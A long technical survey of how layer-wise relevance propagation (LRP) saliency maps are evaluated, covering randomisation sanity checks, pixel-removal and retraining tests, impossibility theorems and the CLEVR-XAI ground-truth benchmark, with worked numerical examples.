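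Contrastive LRP, which Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed in 2018, tries to recover information about the class by subtracting one map from another. As Sixt and colleagues describe it, the user makes one z+ map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes together, rescales each to add up to 1, subtracts the second from the first, and sets negative results to zero.

In the two-neuron example, subtracting the four-layer "dog" result from the four-layer "cat" result gives (0.0081, −0.0081). Setting the negative number to zero leaves only the first neuron's 0.0081. Rescaled for display, the map would show all the relevance on the first neuron, although the two original maps differed by less than one percentage point.

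The subtraction shows what favoured this class over the others. It also removes whatever the two maps share, which makes maps of pictures with several objects easier to read. But the result no longer adds up to the class score, and it depends on a difference that shrinks with every layer. After 16 layers like those in the example, only about four billionths would be left. Sixt and colleagues therefore conclude that contrastive LRP does not solve the convergence problem.

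### When the map should stay the same

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), several of whom helped to develop LRP, defend methods that do badly on the randomisation test. They agree that a map should respond to the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change.

They began with two tests that ranked the methods in roughly opposite orders. One was the randomisation test. In the other, according to the supplement to the paper's 2022 version, they took the 30 regions with the highest average scores in a map for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, replaced them one by one with blurred copies, and recorded how quickly the network's probability for the class fell. On three networks, it fell much faster when the regions were chosen using guided backpropagation or several LRP variants than when they were chosen using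 the gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients.

Part of the reason is noise. SSIM includes this factor, where C is a small constant:

(2 × covariance of the two maps + C) / (variance of map 1 + variance of map 2 + C)

If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives about 0.5, and a covariance of 0 gives about 0.005. Binder and colleagues prove that, when the covariance isn't negative, the expected similarity is lowest at zero covariance. A method that produced new random noise for every network would therefore get an almost perfect score. Binder and colleagues also show that rank correlation and squared error have the same weakness. Shattered gradients behave somewhat like noise, so gradient-based methods may score better than they should.

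Randomising the top of a network also leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whatever their weights. A faithful map should therefore give the lake no relevance before or after randomisation. Binder and colleagues illustrated this on VGG-16 with a composite that used the γ rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. They kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomised the rest five times. The outline of a fish and the edge of a golf ball continued to stand out in the maps, while the lake and grass stayed irrelevant.

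Strong activations also tend to stay influential when a neuron's weights are random. Suppose a neuron has two equally large groups of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Suppose also that its weights are random and centred on zero, and that the strong group contributes positively. A second theorem from Binder and colleagues shows that the weak group then has at most about a 3% chance of contributing as much or more. This limit rises with the number of weak activations, reaching 25% when there are a hundred times as many weak activations as strong ones. The theorem covers only one neuron, but the pictures from VGG-16 suggest, without proving, that whole networks behave similarly.

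Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The map barely changed, and a large change would have been a mistake because the output had barely changed either.

These are good reasons not to treat the smallest similarity as the best result. But they don't explain why the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" are so similar, because both came from one trained network with no random weights. Some similarity is expected, since background that the lower layers filter out is irrelevant to both classes, but that doesn't justify nearly identical patterns on the animal.

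The blurring experiment doesn't settle whether the maps depend on the class being explained either. It follows one class per picture, and in most ImageNet pictures one object dominates, so a map that marks the main object for every class could still do very well.

### Changing the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the pictures usually used in these checks can make a method fail even if it responds to the network's weights. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a blank background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so the method may produce a map of the digit for both a trained network and a random one.

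They built tasks in which a trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. One came from a group of five classes that determined the label, and the other from a group that didn't matter. They trained a network until it was right about 77% of the time. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso with this network, but highlighted both photographs with a random one. So guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. The plain gradient also passed.

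Yona and Greenfeld did not test LRP. They compared a trained network with a completely random one, so the maps could have changed because the lower layers also differed. The experiment shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but not that it responds to the last layer or can separate two classes within one network.

They conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both passed on suitable tasks. Binder and colleagues note that the original version is also sensitive to the choice of network and task.

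### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the problems with noise and layer order. Their "smooth" version averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of a picture before comparing networks, so that random irregularities largely cancel. They also randomise the layers from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers can't keep passing on their features.

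As Binder and colleagues would expect, averaging made the gradient methods look worse and hardly affected the z+ rule. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18. The kind of noise that this averaging removes therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

Their "efficient" version doesn't compare the two maps directly. It measures how complex each map is and calculates the relative increase after all the weights have become random:

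(complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Complexity here is the entropy of the map's values, which is high if the values are spread evenly over many levels and low if most are alike. Under this test, guided backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient, and no method was best on every task. LRP-ε sometimes scored slightly worse than a map of random numbers.

I doubt that this version measures how well a map responds to a change in the network. Entropy doesn't depend on where the values are, so the score could be zero even if all the relevance correctly moved from a cat to a dog.

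Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each test is under slight and severe disturbances to the inputs or the network. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the repaired ones between 0.53 and 0.74. At least one repaired version beat the original in each of the 16 comparisons, but often by less than the variation between runs. All the explanation methods did poorly in absolute terms, but all of them, including the z+ rule, passed in the minimal sense that their maps changed to some degree when the weights did.

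### Maps that resemble the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a more recent explanation in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. These maps often look like the picture itself, and they argue that the z+ rule and guided backpropagation both produce this likeness by filtering out negative terms.

In a layer of neurons with random weights, each neuron's weights form an arrow, and without a bias the neuron switches on when its arrow points roughly the same way as the input. The active neurons' arrows spread out around the input's direction, so their sum points in nearly that direction. An ordinary gradient adds some of these arrows and subtracts others, so the result no longer resembles the input. A rule that removes the subtractions preserves the resemblance. Zheng and colleagues prove this for one hidden layer with many random neurons.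 They then argue that alignment in one layer improves alignment in the layer below, though their proof requires the arrows to be equally long and at right angles to each other. The weights in their trained VGG-16 fit that condition less well than random weights do.

On this account, random weights shouldn't disturb the maps much, because random arrows still surround the input, but removing most of the weights should. In a test on VGG-16, Zheng and colleagues replaced upper-layer weights with random numbers and, separately, set most of them to zero. The maps lost much more of their content when most of the weights were zero than when they were random.

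They take this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, which they think implies that no change to the top layers could alter the maps. But the theorem excludes columns of zeros and columns at right angles, and deleting most of the weights could easily create both. The result is therefore consistent with both explanations.

They also sent relevance back from only the largest tenth of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest tenth of those above zero. When they started from the upper layers, both maps were nearly the same as the original. This suggests that large activations are not the main reason maps survive randomisation. We would expect this result from the rank-one theorem, though, because the starting point makes little difference once relevance has passed through enough layers.

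For the z+ rule, Zheng and colleagues also leave out the division by each neuron's positive contributions, arguing that software rescales the finished map anyway. But rescaling multiplies every value in the map by the same number, whereas this division differs from neuron to neuron. Their account may still be roughly right for the z+ rule, but their proof doesn't cover the exact rule.

Zheng and colleagues suggest reading these maps as the information from the picture that reaches the network's decision, rather than as scores for how much each pixel mattered. This reading is useful but more modest than the usual claim for LRP. For a trained network, the maps kept the edges of a bird and lost the leaves and branches behind it.

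### What passing or failing proves

Passing the randomisation test proves that a map depends on the weights in some way, but not that it depends on them correctly, since random noise passes too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, a 2025 paper on a new kind of image classifier, found that the classifier's maps changed a great deal after randomisation. It takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees, which doesn't follow.

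Failing a randomisation test is informative only if the network's output changed and a faithful map would have changed with it. The evidence against using the z+ rule in every layer is strong because it doesn't rest on randomisation alone. The theorem predicts that the class's influence on the map will fade, and the maps for different classes of one trained network were nearly the same. Such a map is therefore not a reliable way to learn why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

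The evidence against composites is weaker, because their maps can move from one object to another when the class being explained changes. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the γ rule, which allows negative shares, but the rule approaches z+ as γ grows. How much class information survives will depend on γ and on how many layers use the rule. Binder and colleagues explained only the correct class for their pictures of a fish and a golf ball, so those examples don't show how much survives.

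A better test would use photographs with two objects that the network recognises, such as a dog and a cat. For each rule, we would make a map for each class, then cover the regions where the dog map is stronger than the cat map. This should lower the dog score more than the cat score. The average of the two maps is a useful baseline because it contains no information about which class we asked for. If the separate maps predict the drops in the two scores no better than their average does, the rule's class information is useless. Artificial scenes such as CLEVR, where the right region is known, allow a stricter check.

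Comparing maps for two possible breeds of one dog would be a stricter test than comparing maps for two dogs of different breeds in one photograph. With only one dog, moving relevance from one object to another can't help, so the maps for the two breeds have to differ in details such as ears and fur. If Sixt and colleagues are right, composites that use the αβ rule in their convolutional layers should do much worse on this test than on photographs of a dog and a cat.

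## Do the maps predict what happens when inputs are removed?

The most common way to test any kind of map is to cover the parts of the picture it marks. If the network relied on those pixels, covering them should lower its score faster than covering others. Researchers have tested LRP this way since 2015, and it has ranked anywhere from first to nearly last.

### How the removal test works

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, took a test that Bach and colleagues had used on black-and-white images and extended it to colour photographs. A journal published the work in 2017. The test has four steps:

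1. Divide the picture into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by relevance.
2. Fill the most relevant square with random colours and record the network's score for the class.
3. Do the same to the next square, leaving the earlier ones filled, and continue until 100 squares are gone. That is about 16% of the picture.
4. Average the fall in the score over all the steps, including the start, where the fall is zero.

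The result is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. In the formula, f(x₀) is the score for the intact picture, f(xₖ) is the score after k squares are removed, and L is the total number of squares removed.

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ (f(x₀) − f(xₖ)), averaged over all pictures

Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 10, and we remove three squares. In the order chosen by one map, the score drops to 6, 4 and 3, so the falls from 10 are 0, 4, 6 and 7 and the AOPC is 4.25. Another map ranks the important square last, so the score drops to 9, 8 and 3 and the AOPC is 2.5.

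The test can also run in reverse, removing the least relevant squares first. If the map is good, the score should then stay high for as long as possible.

AOPC depends only on the order in which a map ranks the squares. If a horse classifier relies on a copyright tag, two maps that rank all the squares in the same order get the same AOPC, even if one gives the tag 60% of the relevance and the other gives it 80%. For the example neuron with inputs A, B and C, five of the six rules compared earlier rank the inputs A, C, B, and the w² rule differs only in making B and C equal. A removal test could therefore hardly distinguish the rules there, although they differ on whether B counted against the output. In deep networks the rules often produce different orders, so the test can compare them, but it still doesn't show whether the amounts of relevance are right.

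### The first comparison

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with two older methods, using 5,040 pictures each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places. One method takes the size of the gradient at each pixel, ignoring its sign. The other, deconvolution, sends a signal backward through the network and discards the negative part at every ReLU.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. LRP-ε did slightly better than the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1. On SUN397, the gradient did worse than removing squares in random order.

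Samek and colleagues were testing their own method, but they used other researchers' networks and kept the settings from the original LRP paper rather than tuning them to the test. So it is unlikely that LRP scored best because its developers had fitted the rules to AOPC.

A more important limitation is that the comparison left out gradient × input. On a ReLU network, LRP-ε with a small ε is nearly the same as gradient × input, and one of the settings tested was ε = 0.01. LRP's lead over the plain gradient may therefore have come partly from multiplying by the input and keeping the sign, neither of which requires propagation rules.

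The gradient's poor result on SUN397 also shows that performance depends on the pictures tested. The same network, trained on MIT Places, classified both collections of scenes, and on MIT Places the gradient at first did clearly better than random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 pictures were less like those the network had learned from, which made its gradients less meaningful there.

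The developers also cited how well the maps compressed as evidence. LRP maps averaged about 154 kilobytes, deconvolution maps about 166, and gradient maps about 181. The developers took a small file as a sign that a map highlights little beyond the relevant regions. But a map can compress well and still highlight the wrong regions, so file size is weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Near the bottom in 2024

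Klein, Lüth and colleagues, who did not develop LRP, reached a different result in a much larger comparison, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). They tested 17 explanation methods with 20 measures, 11 of which concerned faithfulness.

On pictures, LRP ranked between 11th and 16th on ten of the eleven faithfulness measures and first on the other, sufficiency. On the test that Samek and colleagues introduced, LRP came 15th, the plain gradient 14th and gradient × input 7th. LRP did little better on three-dimensional medical scans, where its average rank for faithfulness was 13th.

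Klein and colleagues chose each method's settings by looking at maps for five examples per data set. This avoided tuning the methods to the measures, but it may have favoured settings that made attractive maps. For LRP, they used the ε and γ rules (γ = 0.25) in convolutional networks and the z+ rule in transformers, because they considered it the only one that worked there.

One of the three image networks was a transformer, so the overall ranking combines results from LRP composites with results from a rule that later researchers have replaced for transformers. Klein and colleagues found that LRP's ranks differed greatly between convolutional networks and transformers, particularly for three-dimensional data, and attributed this partly to the change of rule. They also had to replace some activation functions in the convolutional networks before applying LRP.

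They attribute the low ranks to LRP giving most of the relevance to very few inputs and so leaving out others that matter. They expected that a different rule in a given layer could change this, but thought it would need tuning for each picture. If they are right, a good LRP map may exist for each picture, but a user would have trouble finding it without already knowing what it should show.

The benchmark is still fair evidence against assuming that a standard composite will do well on a new network. It is weaker evidence against LRP as a whole, because the main ranking includes only one choice of rules for each kind of network. It also can't be used to tell why LRP did so much better in 2015, because the networks, the rules and the competing methods had all changed in between.

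### First place on single-cell models

LRP came first again in a November 2026 paper, *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, by Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues. They studied three transformers that read the activity of genes in a single cell. Two, both versions of Cell2Sentence, treat the cell as a list of gene names sorted by activity. The third, scGPT, combines each gene's name with its level of activity. A simple classifier on top of each model predicts the cell type.

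The team removed inputs in both directions and subtracted one area under the curve from the other:

score = area when removing the least relevant first − area when removing the most relevant first

Higher scores are better, and a random ranking should score about zero. The table lists the scores on each model for the study's two sets of LRP rules for transformers.

| Method | scGPT | Cell2Sentence (Gemma) | Cell2Sentence (Pythia) |
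|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, higher-scoring rules | 5.140 | 1.085 | 1.283 |
| LRP, lower-scoring rules | 4.948 | 0.945 | 1.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.576 | 0.068 | 1.160 |
| Attention rollout | 0.885 | −0.002 | 0.017 |
| Gradient × input | 0.268 | −0.121 | −0.600 |
| Random | −0.008 | 0.005 | 0.013 |

(Attention rollout uses only the weights with which a transformer combines information from different positions.)

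Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same score to choose between two sets of LRP rules for each model, which could have favored LRP. But this choice doesn't explain why LRP came first, because the lower-scoring set also beat every other method on all three models. Other LRP settings also differed between the models, and tuning those may have raised LRP's scores. That matters most for the Pythia model, where the lower-scoring rules were only 0.038 ahead of Integrated Gradients. On the other two models, the gap is too large for tuning to be a likely explanation.

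The team came from Microsoft Research and two Berlin institutions that have long worked on LRP. The paper's first author had earlier developed LRP rules for another type of network with Montavon and Müller, two of the method's inventors. These ties are a reason to want an independent repetition, though the margins on two of the models are hard to dismiss.

The study also tested this more directly with another model, which predicted how a cell would respond when a particular gene was made more or less active. One of the model's inputs identified the gene. Removing that input reduced the correlation between predicted and actual changes from 0.506 to 0.035. The relevance that LRP had given the input agreed well with the resulting changes in the output, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.814. This is good evidence that LRP can predict the effect of removing an input that the model clearly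 needs.

### Damaged pictures

The tests so far rest on the assumption that the score falls because information has been removed. It may also fall because the altered picture looks strange. A square of random colours has hard edges and a texture rarely found in photographs, and a network can react to these regardless of what the square covers.

Samek and colleagues chose random colours because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the network's score. They also reported each result relative to removing squares in random order, which corrects for the average effect of the damage. But the effect can also depend on which squares are removed together. Removing a hundred scattered squares breaks up the outlines of everything in a picture, while removing a hundred adjoining ones leaves most of the picture intact. A map could therefore do well on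 this test because the squares it marks as most relevant are spread out.

For each explanation method, Tomsett and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked whether the pictures whose maps did well on one version of the test also did well on another. For deep Taylor maps, which come from LRP's own theory, the rank correlation between filling removed pixels with random colours and filling them with the average colour was 0.58. For the other methods it was between 0.57 and 0.77, so changing the fill value changed a good part of the result.

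Switching from removing the most relevant regions first to removing the least relevant first often mattered even more. Results from the two tests correlated at only 0.16 for deep Taylor maps, though at as much as 0.77 for a method based on Shapley values. A third measure, which correlates the scores in a map with the effects of removing inputs, correlated at only 0.24 with the test that removes the most relevant regions first. Sarpong and Commey conclude that nobody should treat a single measure as authoritative, and that researchers should report where several measures disagree.

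Klein and colleagues found such disagreement on a larger scale. For four of their methods, including gradient × input and DeepLIFT, the measures' rankings agreed significantly better than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases. Someone who favored a particular method could often find a measure that ranked it first. But this disagreement can't explain LRP's low ranks in their benchmark, because ten of the eleven faithfulness measures gave it fairly similar ranks.

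Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, following Blücher and others, subtract the two areas to reduce the influence of damage to the inputs. Some of that influence should cancel because both curves come from damaged inputs. It cancels completely only if the damage is equally harmful in both orders, which seems unlikely when one order destroys a compact object and the other destroys scattered background.

### Training the network on what is left

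Another remedy is to train a new network on the damaged pictures, so that they resemble its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed this method and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes each picture's most relevant inputs, as ranked by the map, trains a network from scratch on the result, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy drops a lot, the removed inputs carried information about the answer.

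They checked the method on artificial data in which they knew which inputs were informative. With retraining, the test worked as it should. Accuracy began to fall only when 75% of the inputs had been removed and removal reached the informative ones.

The test requires a lot of training. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of explanation method and removal level, to average out the randomness of training. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports the test for eight methods at five levels with three runs each, or 120 rounds of training. That was too many for ImageNet, so the test used a collection of much smaller pictures.

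Retraining also means that ROAR tests whether a map is true to the data more than whether it is true to the model. A classifier might recognise horses only by a copyright tag that appears in every horse picture in a collection. A faithful map would mark the tag. ROAR would then delete the tag and train a new network, which would learn to recognise the horse itself and be just as accurate. The faithful map would get a poor score because the new network didn't need the tag. *GANMEX* (2020) notes more generally that ROAR evaluates a series of retrained models, and so indicates how well a method finds the key features of the data.

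Hooker and colleagues recognised a related problem. If several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Another problem is that if a map always traces the animal, the deleted area has the shape of a horse or a cat, and the new network can learn to identify the animal from that shape.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD, a related test without retraining. A likely reason is that a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't recover a whole missing region. In line with this bias, Klein and colleagues found that the six methods with the coarsest maps took the top six places on ROAD, while LRP, whose maps are much finer, came 16th. The bias may therefore explain part of LRP's low rank on ROAD, but LRP also did badly on measures with no known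 bias towards blur.

### Training for removal from the start

ROAR trains a new network for every map. It takes less computation to train one network on examples with missing inputs before explaining it. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues set two conditions for any faithful explanation. The explanation must predict the effect of a change to the input (agreement), and the network must have been trained on the kind of changed input used in the test (validity).

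Their language model, Steerling-8B, meets the second condition because it is trained to reconstruct words hidden behind a special mask symbol. The hidden words are chosen at random and can be a small part of the text or all of it. Masking a word later to see how the output changes therefore gives the model a kind of input it saw in training. By contrast, Madsen and colleagues argue, filling a gap with zeros or random words tests how a model extrapolates to inputs it has never seen.

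This removes much of the trouble with fill values and allows every explanation method to be tested on the same network. Random masking still rarely removes all of a text's most relevant words, but it can. The main limitation is that most existing networks weren't trained this way. Madsen and colleagues credit earlier work with doing the same by fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further. Fine-tuning could change what the model relies on, so a map that passes the test describes the fine-tuned model and may not describe the original.

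None of this work tested LRP. To compare its rules fairly, researchers could likewise train an image classifier with random regions masked and then run the ordinary removal test on it.

### When nothing happens

Removal tests also become uninformative if the network is too robust to missing inputs. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, September 2026) reported such a case. It used Faithfulness Correlation, a common measure that correlates the relevance of random groups of inputs with the effect of masking them, as does the sensitivity-n test of Ancona and colleagues.

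The average scores for 118 combinations of an image network and an explanation method ran from −0.072 to 0.085, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scores for individual pictures typically varied by 0.23 around their average, so scores differed much less between methods than between pictures. Methods that reliably located the object scored no better than those that didn't.

Averages vary less than individual pictures, so the spread between pictures overstates how far chance would move an average. With the full benchmark's 100 pictures, chance would typically shift an average by about 0.023. Even if every true value were zero, the most extreme of 118 such averages would be about 0.06 from zero. The observed extremes are slightly farther out, so a few of the differences may be real, but they are too small to help anyone choose a method.

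Nishankar and colleagues attribute the result to the robustness of modern image transformers. Hiding an important region barely changes the score, so the map has almost nothing to predict. They propose judging maps by conservation and by agreement with Shapley values for image segments. Conservation is a poor substitute because their method is a version of LRP, which was designed to have it, and many bad maps have it too. Shapley values are better, but computing them also requires running the network on images with segments missing, so the choice of fill value still matters.

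### When one input can replace another

Removing an important input may have no effect on the output. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two inputs, max(x₁, x₂), and both are 1. The output is 1, and it stays 1 if we set either input to zero, because the other is still 1. Both leave-one-out scores are therefore 0, even though setting both inputs to zero lowers the output to 0.

A map that conserves relevance has to add up to 1, so it can't match two scores of 0.

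| | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| LRP, network computing x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LRP, network computing ½ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ½ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both networks compute the maximum for inputs that aren't negative. In the first, the ReLU is off, so all the relevance goes to x₁. In the second, only the neuron that adds the inputs is on, and it divides the relevance equally. These maps differ from the leave-one-out scores because they divide up the output, while leave-one-out measures how much the output would drop without each input, so a disagreement between the two isn't by itself an error.

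The function bends at (1, 1), but the same problem arises at (1, 0.99), where it doesn't. The leave-one-out scores there are 0.01 and 0. LRP-0 assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂ in either network, while the z+ rule, applied to the second network, assigns about 0.505 and 0.495. The output depends on x₁ alone for small changes, which supports the LRP-0 map, but x₂ would determine the output if x₁ fell by more than 0.01, which the z+ map reflects better. Both leave-one-out scores are nearly zero, so they can't show which map is right.

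Removing several inputs together would show that one of them has to be present. But the ordinary removal test still can't distinguish between the maps at (1, 1), because the output stays at 1 after the first removal and drops to 0 after the second, whichever input is removed first.

Real pictures contain a lot of this redundancy. A dog usually has two visible eyes, and neighbouring pixels are nearly the same. This may partly explain why You and colleagues found almost no correlation between AttnLRP maps and the effects of deleting single pixels. Interpreting a low correlation requires measuring the redundancy, for instance by also removing pairs of pixels or whole regions.

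### What the impossibility theorems prove

Maps can fail to predict the effects of changes for a more general reason. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) studied methods with two properties in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. First, the shares add up to the difference between the output and the average output over some reference inputs. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's share depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

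They proved that, if the range of possible models is moderately rich, a map from such a method doesn't justify concluding that its user can do better than guessing at predicting the model's response to changed inputs, finding changes that would reverse a decision, or detecting that the model relies on a misleading feature. The result can fail to hold under strong extra assumptions about the data or the training.

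Two functions of a single input illustrate the problem:

f(x) = ½x

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

Both f and g output 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0. With 0 as the reference, a method whose shares add up to the change in output must give x a share of 1 for both functions. This correctly predicts how much each output drops if we set x to 0. But if we raise x slightly above 2, f rises and g falls, and we can't predict either direction from the share.

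The theorem doesn't cover LRP directly. LRP's shares add up to the output itself, and its user doesn't supply reference inputs. An LRP map can also depend on how a network computes a function, whereas the theorem is about methods that depend only on the function, the reference and the input.

Even so, LRP can have the same weakness. With only one input, any rule that conserves relevance exactly must give x the whole unit for both f and g, so the relevance can't show that they respond differently to small changes in x. LRP-0 with biases in the denominator avoids this by giving x a relevance of 1 for f and −2 for g. Dividing by the input recovers the true slopes of ½ and −1, so the user can correctly predict the effect of small changes, but the relevance for g no longer adds up to the output.

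*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose one model predicts weight from height in inches, and another, equally accurate, uses height in centimetres. A faithful ranking will put inches first for one model and centimetres first for the other, so it can't be stable across equally good models unless it leaves the order of the two inputs undecided. The theorem makes no assumption about the type of model or the method, so it applies to LRP rankings too. This is a problem for people who want to draw conclusions about the data from one model's map, but it isn't evidence that the map is wrong about that model.

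### Removal and the internal computation

Removal tests use only a network's inputs and outputs. If two networks compute the same function, removing the same inputs in the same order has the same effect on both, even if they work differently inside. For example, moving the brackets in the product of 2, 3 and 4 changes the AttnLRP map, but setting any factor to zero still makes the output 0. Every ranking of the factors gets the same removal score wherever the brackets are, so the test can't show whether either map describes the calculation it came from.

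A high removal score shows that the map ranks inputs roughly by how much the output degrades when someone masks them in the order and with the fill value used in the test. This is useful to a doctor deciding which part of a scan to look at again, or to an engineer looking for a shortcut like the copyright tag. A high score doesn't show that the relevance passed through the hidden layers corresponds to what the neurons there did.

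To test that, researchers would have to change the activations of hidden neurons. They could set a neuron's activation to zero, or to its value for another picture, and check whether the neuron's relevance predicts the change in the output. This test would have the same difficulties as removing inputs, because another neuron might compensate for the change, and the altered activations might form a pattern that the layer below never produces.

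## Do the maps match cases where the right answer is known?

Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photo classifier, so researchers rely on indirect tests such as removing pixels. They have also constructed cases in which they know at least part of the answer in advance. In some, they know which object a question is about. In others, they generated the data and know which inputs carry the signal. In a few, they set the network's weights by hand and know the whole calculation. The first two kinds of case test whether a map marks the right object or the inputs that carry the signal, but only a hand-built network allows a direct check of whether the map shows how the network decides.

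### Questions about coloured shapes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated pictures of three to ten balls, cubes and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The network receives a picture and a question, such as "What is the small cyan ball made of?" The benchmark has 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions about a single object, and 100,000 complex questions. The program that draws each picture also records the outline of every object, so the researchers know which pixels belong to the object in the question.

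This test is stricter than comparing maps with boxes drawn around objects in photographs, because the background contains no useful information, the objects appear in random places, and the right region depends on the question.

Arras and colleagues scored the maps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total that falls on the right object. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that fall on the object, where K is the number of pixels the object covers. The average target object covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so a map that marked pixels at random would score about 0.03 on either measure. The table lists average scores for simple questions that the network answered correctly.

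| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, z+ rule with the box rule in the first layer | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| LRP, z+ rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The winning LRP setup is the one originally recommended based on deep Taylor decomposition. A composite with LRP-ε in the last three layers did about as well or slightly worse. LRP-ε in every layer did very poorly, which is unsurprising because it is so close to gradient × input.

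Some of the numbers make the methods look better than they are. Arras and colleagues chose each method's best settings on the same benchmark they used to compare them. This mattered a lot for Integrated Gradients, which scored only 0.27 with a black reference image instead of one in the average colour. The mass accuracy of 0.85 is also a share of squared relevance, because the best-scoring way of combining the three colour channels squared the values. If one pixel on the object had a relevance of 3 and one outside it had 1, squaring would raise the object's share from 75% to 90%. Rank accuracy doesn't have this problem, and LRP came first on that measure too.

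Gradient × input was also at a disadvantage because the grey background had pixel values above zero and could therefore receive relevance. Arras and colleagues expect that shifting the pixel values to an average of zero would have helped.

The study also used colour questions to check whether the network relied on the target objects, since a network can only read an object's colour from the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy on these questions was 0.87, about the same as before. When relevance on any object counted as correct, LRP scored 0.96 and Integrated Gradients 0.97, so the relevance that missed the target fell mostly on other objects rather than the background.

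The maps can also suggest why an answer was wrong. In one picture, the network gave the color of a yellow ball as brown, and LRP's relevance was on a nearby brown cylinder. In another, it gave the color of a red ball as brown, but the relevance was on the ball. The network seems to have used the wrong object in the first picture and got the right object's color wrong in the second.

Arras and colleagues concluded that LRP, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were the most accurate methods they tested. They also doubted the finding by Sixt and colleagues that z+ maps stop depending on the class being explained. They suggested that this may become a serious problem only in networks much deeper than theirs, which had 12 layers.

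### The question moves the map, but the answer hardly does

Sixt and Landgraf checked this by training a network of the same design, which reached almost the same accuracy (93.5% versus 93.3%). For 1,000 maps made with the z+ rule, they compared the explanation of the correct answer with an explanation of a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with an explanation of the correct answer to a different question.

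In the examples shown, explaining the wrong answer made no visible difference to the maps, while changing the question moved the relevance to other objects. Most pixels changed little in either comparison, but about ten times as many changed by nearly the full range of the scale when the question changed as when the explained answer did.

Sixt and Landgraf trace this to the design of the network:

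1. The convolutional layers reduce the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 positions.
2. The network pairs every position with every position, which makes 4,096 pairs, and attaches a summary of the question to each pair.
3. Several layers process each pair together with the question. Positions that match the question tend to produce a stronger response.
4. The network adds up the results for all the pairs, and the last three layers choose an answer from the totals.

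A small example shows how this can produce a good map for any answer. Suppose the question is about a ball, and the totals in step 4 are two numbers. Pairs that include the ball contribute 9 to the first number and 8 to the second, and all other pairs contribute 1 and 2. If the answer "rubber" depends only on the first number and "metal" only on the second, the z+ rule sends 90% of the relevance to the ball's pairs for "rubber" and 80% for "metal". If the question is about a cube instead, the cube's pairs contribute the most and the relevance moves to them.

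The benchmark and the replication are compatible because every answer to a given question has the same target object. A map can score well by highlighting the object the question is about, even if it contains almost no information about why the network chose one answer over another.

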